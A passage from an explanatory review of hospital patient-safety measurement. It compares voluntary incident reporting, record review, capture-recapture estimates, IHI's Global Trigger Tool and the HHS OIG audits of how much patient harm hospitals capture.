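The doctors' reports were also more useful for prevention. Physicians judged 62.5% of the reported events preventable, against 32% of those found by record review. These percentages match 30 of 48 and 14 of 44, so they seem to cover only the events that one method found and the other missed. A doctor who was on the ward may know that a test result went unread for a day, while a reviewer sees only that the patient got worse.

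Prompting can't fully explain why O'Neil's doctors did so well, because Jha and colleagues also encouraged staff to report and received just 23 reports. But Jha's team asked nurses and pharmacists, while O'Neil's asked the doctors who were looking after the patients. O'Neil's record review also found adverse events in only about 2.7% of admissions, while Sari's reviewers found harm in 10.9%. The hospitals and definitions differed, but the doctors may have done well partly because the review they were compared with missed a lot or had a high threshold for counting an injury.

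The study also lasted only four months. It shows that doctors can report many injuries when someone keeps asking them, but not whether they would still do so after three years.

### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many items are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a pond, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and find marks on 20, they infer that they had marked about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

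In O'Neil's study, the doctors' reports are the first catch and the record review is the second. Of the 85 events in the review, the doctors had also reported 41, or 48%. If the doctors reported 48% of all events, and that came to 89, the total must have been about 185. In general, if the first method finds n₁ events, the second finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total N is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (89 × 85) / 41 ≈ 185

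The two methods found 133 different events, so this estimate implies about 52 more that neither method found. It would mean that nearly 6% of admissions had an adverse event, about twice the share that either method found by itself.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of injuries in hospitals. Heavy bleeding that requires an emergency operation will alarm the doctors and take up pages of the record, while a mild drug reaction may go unnoticed and unrecorded. The doctors in O'Neil's study presumably wrote many of the notes that the reviewers read, so an injury that a doctor failed to recognise was likely to be missing from both lists.

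The estimate comes out too low when some events are easier than others for both methods to find. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous injuries, of which each method finds 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each method then finds 90 injuries. The expected overlap is 64 conspicuous injuries and 1 subtle one, so the formula gives (90 × 90) / 65 ≈ 125, although the true number is 200.

The estimate can also be too high. Some reported events leave nothing in the record for a reviewer to find, so the two lists overlap less than they would by chance. Matching the lists carelessly also inflates the estimate, as does counting events that weren't injuries.

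Estimating each type of event separately helps somewhat. For falls in Sari's hospital, the formula gives (48 × 29) / 25 ≈ 56, and the two methods had already found 52 of these. For drug problems it gives (19 × 7) / 2 ≈ 67, nearly three times the 24 they found. But the drug estimate depends on only two shared cases, and a third would have lowered it to 44. Both methods probably missed many drug problems, but there are too few shared cases to estimate reliably how many.

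### What reports can find

Defenders of voluntary reporting value it partly because it can capture near misses, and don't usually claim that it counts harm well. If a pharmacist had stopped the woman's order in time, a reviewer looking for injuries would have had no reason to look closely at her record. The pharmacist could still have reported that the ordering system had filled in an old weight, and the hospital could have fixed the fault before a patient bled.

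Reports also arrive quickly. A record review typically covers patients who went home months earlier, but a nurse can report a faulty pump the same afternoon. The aviation system sometimes sends an alert after a single report if the danger is serious enough.

Pooling reports is especially useful for rare events. Suppose a type of pump fails dangerously once every ten years in each hospital. Staff at any one hospital would see the failure as bad luck, but a system that covers 200 hospitals could receive 20 reports a year. A review of 1,000 records from one hospital would almost certainly miss it.

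Other hazards never reach the record. Doctors don't normally write about staff shortages in a patient's notes, but shortages that had badly compromised care made up 24 of the 81 incidents that staff at Ninewells graded as most serious.

Reports also preserve the story of what happened, which Charles Billings valued when he ran the aviation reporting system. But reporting works better for unusual events than for common ones, according to the National Academies Press chapter. When a badly designed device malfunctions every week, staff learn to work around it and stop thinking of the malfunction as something to report.

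### When reports become statistics

In 2016, Carl Macrae, who had advised a British parliamentary inquiry on investigating safety incidents, argued that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's incident reporting system. Hospitals had built the databases and forms but didn't have enough people to investigate the reports. Airlines use a report to start an inquiry. If a mechanic finds a defective wire in one aircraft, engineers across the industry check the same wire in others. Macrae compared the hospitals' stored reports to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, whose contents were mostly of historical interest only.

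With so many reports and so few investigations, managers and regulators had begun to treat the reports as data. Howell and colleagues note that government regulators used England's national reports to assess hospital safety. Macrae objected that the number of reports depends on what staff notice, what they consider worth reporting and what they expect to happen afterwards. Fewer reports of a problem may mean that the hospital has solved it or that staff have got used to it.

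A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 incidents happen on a ward in a year and staff report 10 of them. A new manager thanks people for reporting and fixes some of what they report. The next year there are only 80 incidents, but staff report 24. Reports have more than doubled while the ward has become safer, and a regulator who judged wards by their number of reports would penalise the new manager. Colorado's mandatory programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. The state's hospitals must also have started reporting a larger share of incidents, since it is hard to believe that they had become so much more dangerous.

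Some regulators therefore treat frequent reporting as a good sign. Macrae accepted that it can reflect a healthy culture but did not think more reporting was always better. If a ward reports the same kind of incident forty times, its staff are willing to speak up, but nobody seems to have acted on the earlier reports.

He also disagreed with those who wanted fuller forms. He thought a report needed only enough detail to show that something deserved investigation, because first accounts are often wrong and investigators will establish the facts. This makes sense if an investigation follows. But England's national system was receiving about 1.7 million reports a year, and nobody could investigate more than a small fraction of them, so for most incidents the form was the only account that anyone outside the ward would read.

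Macrae proposed collecting fewer reports by setting more specific criteria for what to report, while still letting staff report anything else that worried them. He also suggested that hospitals could record common types of falls in some other way. Falls made up about a fifth of the national reports. In the hospital Sari studied, they made up 29 of the 54 incidents that staff reported, and record review alone found 48 of the 52 known falls.

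## From drug alerts to the Global Trigger Tool, 1991 to 2009

Record review found far more harm than voluntary reporting, but few hospitals had the resources to do it every month. Jha's chart reviewers had spent 55 hours a week on nine units of one hospital. To make review routine, hospitals needed a way to catch most of the injuries while reading much less of each record.

The solution was the trigger, a clue in a record that prompts a closer look for harm. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, credit the idea to a 1974 article by Jick. PSNet gives the example of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids such as morphine. If a patient on an ordinary ward receives naloxone, someone may well have given them too much morphine. A reader who checks the medication record for naloxone can find that overdose in a minute, but will miss milder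 overdoses that were not treated with the drug.

### The monitor at LDS Hospital

In the late 1980s the body that accredits American hospitals began to require them to identify drug injuries, according to Evans, Pestotnik and colleagues (1991) in *Development of a computerized adverse drug event monitor*. LDS Hospital, a 520-bed hospital in Salt Lake City, already kept much of its clinical information on a computer system called HELP. In *Computerized surveillance of adverse drug events in hospital patients*, Classen, Pestotnik and Evans (1991) describe how they extended HELP to search for triggers.

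The programs looked for orders for antidotes, sudden orders to stop a drug and certain abnormal laboratory results. Staff could also report a suspected injury. Each day the computer produced a list of patients with possible drug injuries, and a pharmacist read those patients' records to decide whether a drug had harmed them.

Over 18 months the hospital monitored 36,653 patients this way, and Classen and colleagues verified 731 drug injuries in 648 of them. They rated all but 30 as moderate or severe. About nine in ten were predictable or dose-dependent reactions rather than allergies or other reactions peculiar to the patient. Hospitals have a better chance of preventing predictable reactions, for example by adjusting doses.

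Classen and colleagues say traditional methods found nine drug injuries in the same period, but a table of the hospital's yearly counts, *Difference between voluntary and computerized identification of adverse drug events*, lists nine under voluntary reporting for 1988–89, the year before the computer counts begin. The comparison may therefore involve different patients, though that could hardly explain a gap of this size. Part of the gain also came from staff rather than software. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses reported 92 of the 731 injuries to the new system themselves, about ten times as many as traditional methods had found.

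The same table gives 401 drug injuries for the first year of computer surveillance, 598 for the second and 529 for the third. The total stayed above its first-year level, but injuries from drugs to which patients were known to be allergic went from 13 to none, and injuries from drugs that staff administered wrongly went from 20 to 1 and then 2. Presumably the hospital acted on what the monitor found.

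Nobody could say how many injuries the monitor missed, because the pharmacist read only the records on the list. In Jha's later comparison, a similar program found fewer than half of the known drug injuries.

### A version on paper

Most hospitals could not copy LDS's computerised methods. Rozich, Haraden and Resar (2003), in *Adverse drug event trigger tool*, call such methods effective but expensive, because each hospital needed custom software to connect to its pharmacy database. In 2000 IHI brought together 30 doctors, pharmacists, nurses and statisticians who wanted to make hospital medication ten times safer. They needed a way to measure their progress, and designed one that required only paper records and a list of triggers.

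IHI's *Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Drug Events* (2004) lists 19 triggers. Each month a hospital randomly selects 20 records of patients who stayed at least two days. Reviewers check the parts of each record where triggers are likely to appear, such as laboratory results and drug orders, and read further only when they find one. An experienced reviewer has about 20 minutes per record.

In one of IHI's examples, a reviewer finds that a doctor stopped an antibiotic after two doses. On the same day there is an order for diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and the notes describe an itchy red rash. All three are triggers, but the reviewer counts one adverse event because they all come from one allergic reaction.

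The reviewer has to know where to look in the record. In another example, a patient's blood sugar had dropped to 33, well below the trigger level of 50. The doctors' notes contain nothing about it, but a nurse had written that the patient was shaky, lethargic and slightly confused. Without such symptoms, the low reading would have been a trigger but would not have counted as harm.

Rozich and colleagues estimate that the paper tool found about 50 times as many drug injuries as traditional reporting. The ratio is that large mostly because staff had been reporting so few injuries, and it doesn't show what share of all drug injuries the tool found.

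### How a Global Trigger Tool review works

In late 2003 IHI extended the method from drugs to all kinds of physical harm. By 2009, when Griffin and Resar published the second edition of their guide to the Global Trigger Tool, hundreds of hospitals in several countries were using it.

Every two weeks, a hospital draws ten records at random from patients who have gone home or died. The patients must be adults who stayed at least 24 hours. Psychiatric and rehabilitation patients are excluded because the tool has no triggers for them. The discharge summary and coding must be complete, and the patient must have left more than 30 days earlier so that reviewers can see any readmission within 30 days, which is itself a trigger.

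The 53 triggers fall into six modules. Reviewers use the Cares and Medication modules for every record and the other four only where they apply, so a patient who never had an operation needs no surgical triggers. Each trigger can have an innocent explanation:

| Module | Example of a trigger | Points to harm if | Innocent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | Blood transfusion | Surgery or a blood thinner caused the bleeding | The patient lost the blood before the operation |
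| Medication | Naloxone | Staff gave too much of an opioid | The patient had misused drugs |
| Surgical | Intensive care after an operation | Nobody expected it, as after a knee replacement | It was planned, as after major artery surgery |
| Intensive Care | Pneumonia | It began in hospital | It began before admission |
| Perinatal | Delivery with instruments | The instruments injured the mother | The mother was unhurt |
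| Emergency Department | More than six hours in the department | The patient fell and was injured while waiting | The wait caused no complication |

Two reviewers, usually experienced nurses, go through each record separately. They start with the discharge codes and summary, then turn to the medication record, laboratory results and orders, and leave the doctors' daily notes until near the end. When they find a trigger, they read only the passages that could explain it. They also count any harm they find without a trigger. Resar, in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, says such harm makes up about 20% of what reviewers find.

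Each reviewer spends at most 20 minutes on a record, however thick it is. In early tests, reviewers tended to pick thin records, which belong to patients with short stays, so the sample was no longer random. The time limit removes that temptation, but reviewers will miss some events in the thickest records, which belong to patients with long stays, who have had the most time to come to harm. Griffin and Resar accept this because they want a consistent sample of harm, not a complete list.

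The reviewers then compare their findings and agree on a summary. Griffin and Resar estimated that one reviewer working alone would catch about 75% of the events and that the missed ones would mostly be milder. A physician goes through the summary with the reviewers and decides the final number and severity of events, but does not normally read the records.

Most of the savings come from this division of labour and the time limit. Griffin and Resar allow at least three hours per reviewer and half an hour for the physician every two weeks, or about 13 hours of staff time a month.

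### Grading the harm

An adverse event is an unintended physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to, and that led to extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or to death. Psychological harm doesn't count. For doubtful cases, Griffin and Resar suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Would you be happy if the event happened to you?" A perforated bladder is an adverse event even if the surgeon had warned the patient of the risk. A surgical scar is not, because the surgeon intended to make the cut.

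The reviewers give each event a letter from a scale that a US council on medication errors had designed. Categories A to D describe errors that did no harm, so the tool leaves them out and keeps the other five:

- E: temporary harm that required treatment or another intervention
- F: temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one
- G: permanent harm
- H: harm that required an intervention to keep the patient alive
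- I: death

Experienced reviewers use category H only if the patient would have died without help within about an hour, because almost any treatment could be said to save lives in the long run. The category includes a patient who stops breathing after too much morphine, but not one who needs antibiotics for an infected wound. Category I requires only that the event contributed to the death.

### Why the tool leaves out error, preventability and omissions

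IHI had practical reasons for counting harm instead of error. Most errors injure no one, so a hospital could eliminate many of them without making its patients noticeably safer. Griffin and Resar also expected doctors and managers to care more about injured patients than about lapses of procedure, and to look for faults in the system if nobody was asking who had made a mistake. Reviewers also do not judge whether harm was preventable, because advances in medicine would change which harms counted.

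The rule excluding omissions is harder to apply. Griffin and Resar explain that a stroke doesn't count if doctors failed to treat the patient's high blood pressure, but does if a patient taking a blood thinner bled into the brain, because a treatment caused it. Resar adds that a single record rarely contains enough information to judge an omission, and that such judgments sound like accusations.

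But the instructions for some of the tool's triggers conflict with this rule. Pressure ulcers that develop in hospital always count, although many develop because staff did not turn the patient often enough. Griffin and Resar tell reviewers to count most blood clots that form during a hospital stay. So if a bedridden patient never got a preventive blood thinner and developed a clot, it would probably count under that trigger, although the general rule excludes it. A hospital has to decide in advance whether to count such cases and then apply that decision consistently.

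### One record from trigger to verdict

The invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner illustrates how a review works. She came in on Monday, vomited blood on Wednesday and went home after seven days. Two months later, her record appeared in the hospital's sample.

The first reviewer is a nurse. The discharge codes include a bleeding ulcer, and in the next ten minutes she finds five triggers:

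| Trigger | What the nurse finds when she reads further | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diphenhydramine on Monday night | The order was for sleep, and nobody noted a rash | Innocent |
| Scan for a clot in the leg | The clot was the reason she came in, and she had had no recent operation | Innocent |
| Haemoglobin down by at least 25% | It fell from 12.5 to 8.5, or 32%, by Wednesday | Bleed |
| Blood transfusion | She received two units on Wednesday | Bleed |
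| Sudden stop of a drug | The doctor stopped the blood thinner on Wednesday | Bleed |

Diphenhydramine is on the list because doctors often give it for allergic reactions to drugs, but they also prescribe it as a sleep aid. The scan takes longer to rule out. If the woman had had a hip operation three weeks before, the clot would probably have been a complication of the surgery. It would then have counted as a category F event because it brought her into hospital, even if the operation was done elsewhere. The nurse checks the woman's earlier admissions and finds no operation.

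The other three triggers lead to the same bleed, so there is at most one adverse event. The doctor on Wednesday attributed the bleed to the old ulcer and did not mention the drug. But the woman was on a blood thinner when she bled, and an injury counts as an adverse event if care contributed to it. The nurse records one event in category F because the bleed kept the woman in hospital longer.

The second reviewer, a pharmacist, also finds the bleed but chooses category H, reasoning that the woman could have died without blood. The two reviewers ask the physician to decide. The physician concludes that the woman had not needed the transfusion within the hour to survive, because her blood pressure had stayed stable and the transfusion had started three hours after she vomited. The final result is one adverse event in category F.

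The pharmacist also noticed the two different weights and told the people responsible for medication safety, but this did not change the count. The hospital would have recorded the same event in the same category if the woman had bled on the correct dose, or if neither reviewer had seen the weights.

### Three measures from one month

Suppose the woman's record is one of 20 that the hospital reviews for that month. The 20 patients spent 104 days in hospital between them. Four patients had one adverse event each and two had two each, which makes eight events in six patients. Griffin and Resar define three measures:

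8 / 104 × 1,000 ≈ 77 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days

8 / 20 × 100 = 40 adverse events per 100 admissions

6 / 20 × 100 = 30% of admissions with an adverse event

They recommend events per 1,000 patient-days for tracking a hospital over time, because patients who stay longer have more time to come to harm. If this hospital shortened its average stay from 5.2 days to 4 and the daily risk stayed the same, events per 100 admissions would fall from 40 to about 31. Care would appear to have improved, but events per 1,000 patient-days would still be 77.

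The percentage of admissions with an adverse event is the easiest measure to explain to a hospital's board, but the least sensitive to improvement. If the two patients with two events had each had only one, the total number of events would have dropped from eight to six, but the percentage would still be 30%.

Griffin and Resar report that hospitals typically find about 90 events per 1,000 patient-days, 40 per 100 admissions, and at least one event in 30 to 35% of admissions. Resar uses such figures only as a rough check on whether a team is reviewing properly.

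### What changed since the Harvard study

A typical Global Trigger Tool result of 30% is about eight times the Harvard study's 3.7%, although the two methods share a basic structure in which a first reader screens a random sample of records and a physician makes the final decision. *The global trigger tool* (2016), an evidence review for New Zealand's patient safety agency, the Health Quality & Safety Commission, describes trigger tools as an extension of the earlier approach.

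A lower threshold of harm explains part of the gap. Category E includes mild injuries that the Harvard reviewers left out, such as an itchy rash that clears up with an antihistamine or two days of severe nausea after an operation. A hospital that counted only categories F to I would come close to the Harvard threshold. The Harvard physicians also had to rate their confidence that care had caused the injury, but the tool has no such scale.

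The Global Trigger Tool also screens records differently from the Harvard study. It keeps some broad triggers like Harvard's and adds narrow ones, such as a blood sugar below 50, that direct the reviewer to a specific page. The Harvard study reviewed a record further only if it met at least one of 18 criteria, but a reviewer using the trigger tool can count an injury found without a trigger. Some later studies, but not all, found the tool highly sensitive when they checked it against fuller record review.

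The Harvard team and IHI differed most in purpose. The Harvard team wanted a single reliable figure for a whole state, which required about 30,000 records. IHI wanted a hospital to be able to tell whether its patients were safer this year than last, and needed far fewer records for that.

### Why ten records every two weeks can be enough

A single sample of 20 records gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate of harm. If 30% of all admissions involve an adverse event, chance alone could easily produce a monthly figure between about 10% and 50%. Over a year the hospital reviews 240 records, and the range narrows to roughly 24% to 36%.

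Hospitals therefore plot the results in order on a run chart, with one point for every two weeks and a line at the median of the earlier points. In the invented month, the first ten patients had three events in 46 days and the second ten had five in 58 days. Two extra events raised the rate from 65 to 86 per 1,000 patient-days, and nobody should react to a change that small in the number of events. But if nothing has changed, each new point is about equally likely to fall above or below the line, and the chance that the next eight all fall below it is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. A run like that is good evidence that the rate has gone down. Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to collect at least 12 points before drawing conclusions, and say that experienced users prefer 24.

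The method can also track changes in harm when reviewers miss events, as long as they always miss about the same share. If a team finds three-quarters of the events and the true rate falls from 40 per 100 admissions to 20, the team's figure falls from 30 to 15. Both figures are too low, but the hospital correctly learns that harm has halved. This is why Griffin and Resar want the same reviewers to stay for at least a year and to discuss their cases every month.

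For the same reason, they advise against using the tool to compare hospitals. Each team decides how much vomiting counts as harm, so a hospital whose reviewers set a higher threshold could look safer than another with equally good care.

A hospital that compares two years of 240 records each would probably detect a fall in harm from 30% to 20% of admissions, but a fall from 30% to 25% could easily be chance. An injury that happens to one patient in a thousand will usually not appear in a year's sample, so the hospital still needs voluntary reports to learn about it.

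Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis had used the tool on 20 records a month since October 2003. Its rate fell from 35 adverse events per 100 admissions in 2004 to 9.5 in 2006. On 240 records a year, that is a drop from 84 events to about 23, which is far too large to be chance. The hospital was running several safety projects and kept the same reviewers throughout, which makes a real improvement more plausible. But the reviewers worked for the hospital and knew about the projects, and they could have gradually become stricter about which minor injuries to count. To rule that out, someone would have to give them records from 2004, mixed in with new ones and without dates, and see whether they still found as much harm in the 2004 records.

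## The same patients counted by different methods, 2009 to 2025

IHI designed the Global Trigger Tool to follow a single hospital over time, but its best-known result comes from a comparison of methods. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) checked the tool against staff reports and discharge codes in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. The tool found about ten times as many adverse events as the discharge codes, which is the figure in the title, and nearly ninety times as many as staff had reported.

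### Three methods in three hospitals

Classen and colleagues drew a random sample of 795 adults who had spent more than 24 hours in one of three large American teaching hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had outside funding for safety research, their own programmes for detecting incidents, and awards or publications for their safety work, so if voluntary reporting worked well anywhere, it should have worked well there.

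One team of four non-physician reviewers and two physicians applied the tool to all 795 records. The researchers also checked the reports staff had filed in each hospital's reporting system. The third method, the Patient Safety Indicators from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses software to search discharge codes for signs of certain complications. The indicators are cheap to run, and Medicare had used them to compare hospitals.

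The table gives the number of adverse events that each method found:

| Severity | Global Trigger Tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: temporary harm | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| F: temporary harm, new or longer stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| G: permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| H: life-threatening harm | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| I: death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The tool therefore found about 10 times as many events as the indicators (354 / 35) and about 89 times as many as voluntary reporting (354 / 4). The figure in the article's summary, "at least ten times", is true of both comparisons but badly understates the gap between record review and voluntary reporting.

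The summary also calls the events serious, although more than half of those the tool found were in category E, the mildest. Without category E, the tool found 150 events, about 12 times as many as the indicators (12) and 38 times as many as staff reports (4). Staff did not reliably report even severe harm. They reported two cases of permanent harm, but none of the deaths or the 14 cases in which a patient needed help to stay alive.

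The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in reporting because its denominator is only 4. If staff had reported four more of the events that the tool found, the ratio would have dropped from 89 to 44. A count of 4 is not implausibly low, though, since staff in the English hospital that Sari and colleagues studied also reported very little of the harm.

### The missing overlap

The three counts add up to 393, the total Classen and colleagues give for all the methods combined. Taken literally, this means no two methods found the same event. That would be very odd, because reviewers who use the trigger tool start with the discharge codes, and they would have had to overlook all 35 events that software inferred from the same codes. They would also have missed half of the eight fatal events, since the table lists four under the tool and four under the indicators.

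The article's other figures suggest that some events may appear twice. Nine of the 795 patients (1.14%) died. Classen and colleagues give separate death rates for patients with and without an adverse event, which imply that about six of the nine had one. Eight fatal events in six patients are possible if two injuries contributed to the same death, or if a patient died after going home. But the table would look the same if the researchers had listed one injury under two methods.

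If the paper counted each shared event under every method that found it, the total of 393 is too high, but the ratios of 10 and 89 are correct. If it counted shared events only under the trigger tool, then the indicators found more than 35 events and the staff reports more than 4, so both ratios are too high. If it counted them only under the other methods, the trigger tool could have found as many as 393 events, which would raise the ratios to about 11 and 98. Without a figure for the overlap, nobody can use capture-recapture to estimate how much harm all three methods missed.

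### How much the tool itself missed

Classen and colleagues could measure sensitivity only at the hospital they call A, because it was the only one with a fuller review to compare the methods with. A local team led by physicians independently read the sampled patients' complete records, including their longer medical history and their administrative and financial data. The researchers treated this team's verdicts as correct. They also tested the Utah/Missouri classification, which searches for many more discharge codes than the Patient Safety Indicators do.

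| Method, at hospital A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reporting | 0% | 100% |

The claim that the tool finds nearly all harm comes from the 94.9% figure, which has limits. It describes one hospital and one experienced team of reviewers. It also counts patients, so a patient with three adverse events counts as found even if the reviewers noticed only one. An injury that nobody wrote down would be missing from both reviews. Classen and colleagues call the local review a possible proxy for a gold standard, and expect the true rate of harm was higher than any of their methods showed.

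The tool found 94.9% of the harmed patients and the indicators found 5.8%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least one patient was on both lists, though perhaps for different injuries.

The Utah/Missouri result shows that discharge codes can detect much more harm than the indicators did. At the rates in the table, if 333 of a hospital's 1,000 patients were harmed, the indicators would flag about 19 of them, along with 10 unharmed patients. The Utah/Missouri classification would flag about 155 harmed patients and 66 unharmed ones. With either method, roughly two in three flags would be correct. The tenfold gap in the article's title therefore reflects the particular codes in the indicators more than discharge codes in general.

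All the authors had ties to IHI, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study. Two of them, Resar and Griffin, wrote the guide to the tool. These ties are a good reason to look at other hospitals, though the counts may still be right.

### Smaller ratios elsewhere

A Swedish team checked the tool against voluntary reporting with a larger number of reports. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe reviews at a 650-bed hospital in Linköping. The same small team read 20 randomly chosen records a month from 2009 to 2012, 960 in all, and found 271 adverse events in 197 patients. The researchers searched the hospital's reporting system for each event by its date or the patient's birth data. Staff had reported 17 of the 271, or 6.3%.

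The hospital's staff submitted 24,834 reports in those four years, while the wards covered by the review had 128,100 admissions. That is about 19 reports per 100 admissions, compared with 28 adverse events per 100 in the reviewed records. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the reports also covered near misses and other incidents, and some may have come from wards outside the review. Few of the reports concerned the injuries that reviewers found.

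The Swedish comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because they could not see some of the harm. For 40 of the 197 patients, the injury happened during the stay but was discovered only after they left, within 30 days, at another clinic or when they returned to hospital. Others were injured before they arrived. The search could also have missed a report with a wrong date and no patient details. The researchers looked only for reports that matched events they already knew about, so they could not find injuries that staff had reported and reviewers had missed.

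Rutberg and colleagues also cite a study from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Reviewers using the trigger tool found harm in 27.7% of the patients whose records they read, whereas staff reports identified harm in only 5% of patients. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues, in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many adverse events as trigger-based review.

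| Comparison | Trigger-based review | Other method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues, discharge codes | 354 events | 35 events | 10 |
| Classen and colleagues, voluntary reports | 354 events | 4 events | 89 |
| The same, without category E | 150 events | 4 events | 38 |
| Rutberg and colleagues, voluntary reports | 271 events | 17 of the same events | 16 |
| Mayo Clinic, staff reports | 27.7% of patients | 5% of patients | 6 |
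| Hibbert's review, voluntary reports | 100 events | about 4 events | 25 |

The Mayo ratio may be the lowest partly because it counts patients rather than events, so a single report is enough to identify a patient with several injuries. The other ratios against voluntary reports range from 16 to 89. At Sari's hospital, a different kind of record review found 136 harmful incidents and reports found 6, a ratio of about 23.

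Record review finds far more harm than voluntary reporting, but a hospital with 30 reported injuries can't multiply by ten and conclude that 300 patients came to harm. The right multiplier might be 6 or 60, and it would change whenever staff became more or less willing to report.

### Tracing known harm back to the hospital

All of these comparisons except Hibbert's review depended on one or a few hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department had a national sample from an earlier study of how often Medicare patients came to harm. In that study, nurses screened records with a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, and physicians then identified 302 harm events among 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008.

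HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) traced these events to the 195 hospitals where they happened. For each event, the auditors gave the hospital the patient's identity and a description of what happened, and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, an estimated 14% (95% confidence interval, 10% to 18%).

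This was an easy test in one respect, because the hospitals knew exactly what to search for. But the true figure could be somewhat higher, because two years had passed and some hospitals may have lost reports or hesitated to hand over documents that could expose them to lawsuits.

The hospitals' general reporting systems had captured even fewer, 29 of the 293 events, or about 10%. Staff had entered the other 11 of the 40 reported events in specialised systems, such as a log of infections or skin wounds. The people responsible for safety across the hospital usually learned of these only when a department sent them a summary.

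Staff discovered 16 of the 40 reported events through safety checks, such as skin assessments for patients at risk of pressure ulcers or routine reviews of blood cultures. So even this low figure for incident reporting includes some harm that hospitals found by looking for it systematically.

Capture varied greatly by type of harm:

| Type of event | Events in the sample | Captured |
|---|---|---|
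| Falls with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure ulcers | 22 | 5 |
| Delirium or another mental change caused by medication | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding caused by medication | 15 | 2 |
| Low blood sugar caused by medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| All events, including other types | 293 | 40 |

Falls were the harm most likely to be reported here, as in Sari's hospital. Administrators told the auditors they worried that this pattern could distort their priorities. A hospital that relies on reports may spend its money on preventing falls and neglect less conspicuous harm, such as blood clots.

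The invented patient who bled after an overdose of blood thinner would belong in the fourth row, where hospitals captured 2 of 15 events. Real cases of this kind included four patients who died of excessive bleeding after receiving blood thinners, and no incident reporting system recorded any of the four deaths. Hospitals captured 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. Overall, they were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm.

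### Why staff had not reported it

The auditors asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff had not considered the event reportable. The most common reasons were that nobody could see an error (12% of all events), that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), and that the harm was slight or staff had dealt with it (11%). In other cases the event was not on the hospital's list of events that staff must report (9%), or it happened so often that staff had grown used to it (8%).

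Another 25% of events were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report. These explanations are partly guesswork, since the administrators were describing what other people had probably thought two years earlier. Still, they fit the invented case well. The Wednesday doctor saw an old ulcer, a known risk of the drug and no error, and any one of these could have kept him from reporting.

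Staff were understandably confused about what to report. Administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured an event told the auditors they wanted staff to report every instance of harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report to the incident system. HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, draw up a list of potentially reportable events to educate staff.

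Based on the audit's figures, such a list would probably help only up to a point. The events that staff reported, plus the unreported events of types they commonly reported, made up 38% of the total. Staff had therefore reported 14 of every 38 events that they might have been expected to report, or just over a third, about the same share as in Sari's hospital. Even if a perfect list led staff to report every kind of harm as often as they reported the familiar kinds, hospitals would still miss more than 60% of it.

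Cullen's earlier study of drug injuries supports this more pessimistic reading, since its staff already knew what they were supposed to report. The administrators in the federal audit put more of the blame on unclear expectations. Both problems are probably real, but a hospital can clarify its definitions more easily than it can give busy nurses more time.

The organisations that inspect hospitals had put little pressure on them to improve. Federal rules required hospitals to track adverse events, and most hospitals showed compliance by passing an approved accreditor's survey. But officials from the three accreditors told the auditors that surveyors looked mainly at how a hospital used its information on harm. Surveyors did not examine how the hospital collected that information unless something else pointed to a problem, so a hospital could present good projects based on a very incomplete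 list of injuries.

### "Half missed" does not mean half captured

The inspector general's office repeated the audit with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Physicians and nurses had found 299 harm events in the patients' records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals missed half of these events, compared with 86% in the first audit. This looks like a large improvement.

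Hospitals had not captured 49% of the 266 harm events about which they answered, and for another 16% the auditors could not tell, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memorandum, gives the number captured as 94, or 35%. The true share was therefore between 35% and about 51%, depending on how many of the unclear events were in a hospital's system.

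The two audits also counted different things:

| | 2012 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Time until hospitals had to answer | About two years | About five years |
| Events with an answer | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system, general or specialised | An entry in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system |
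| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

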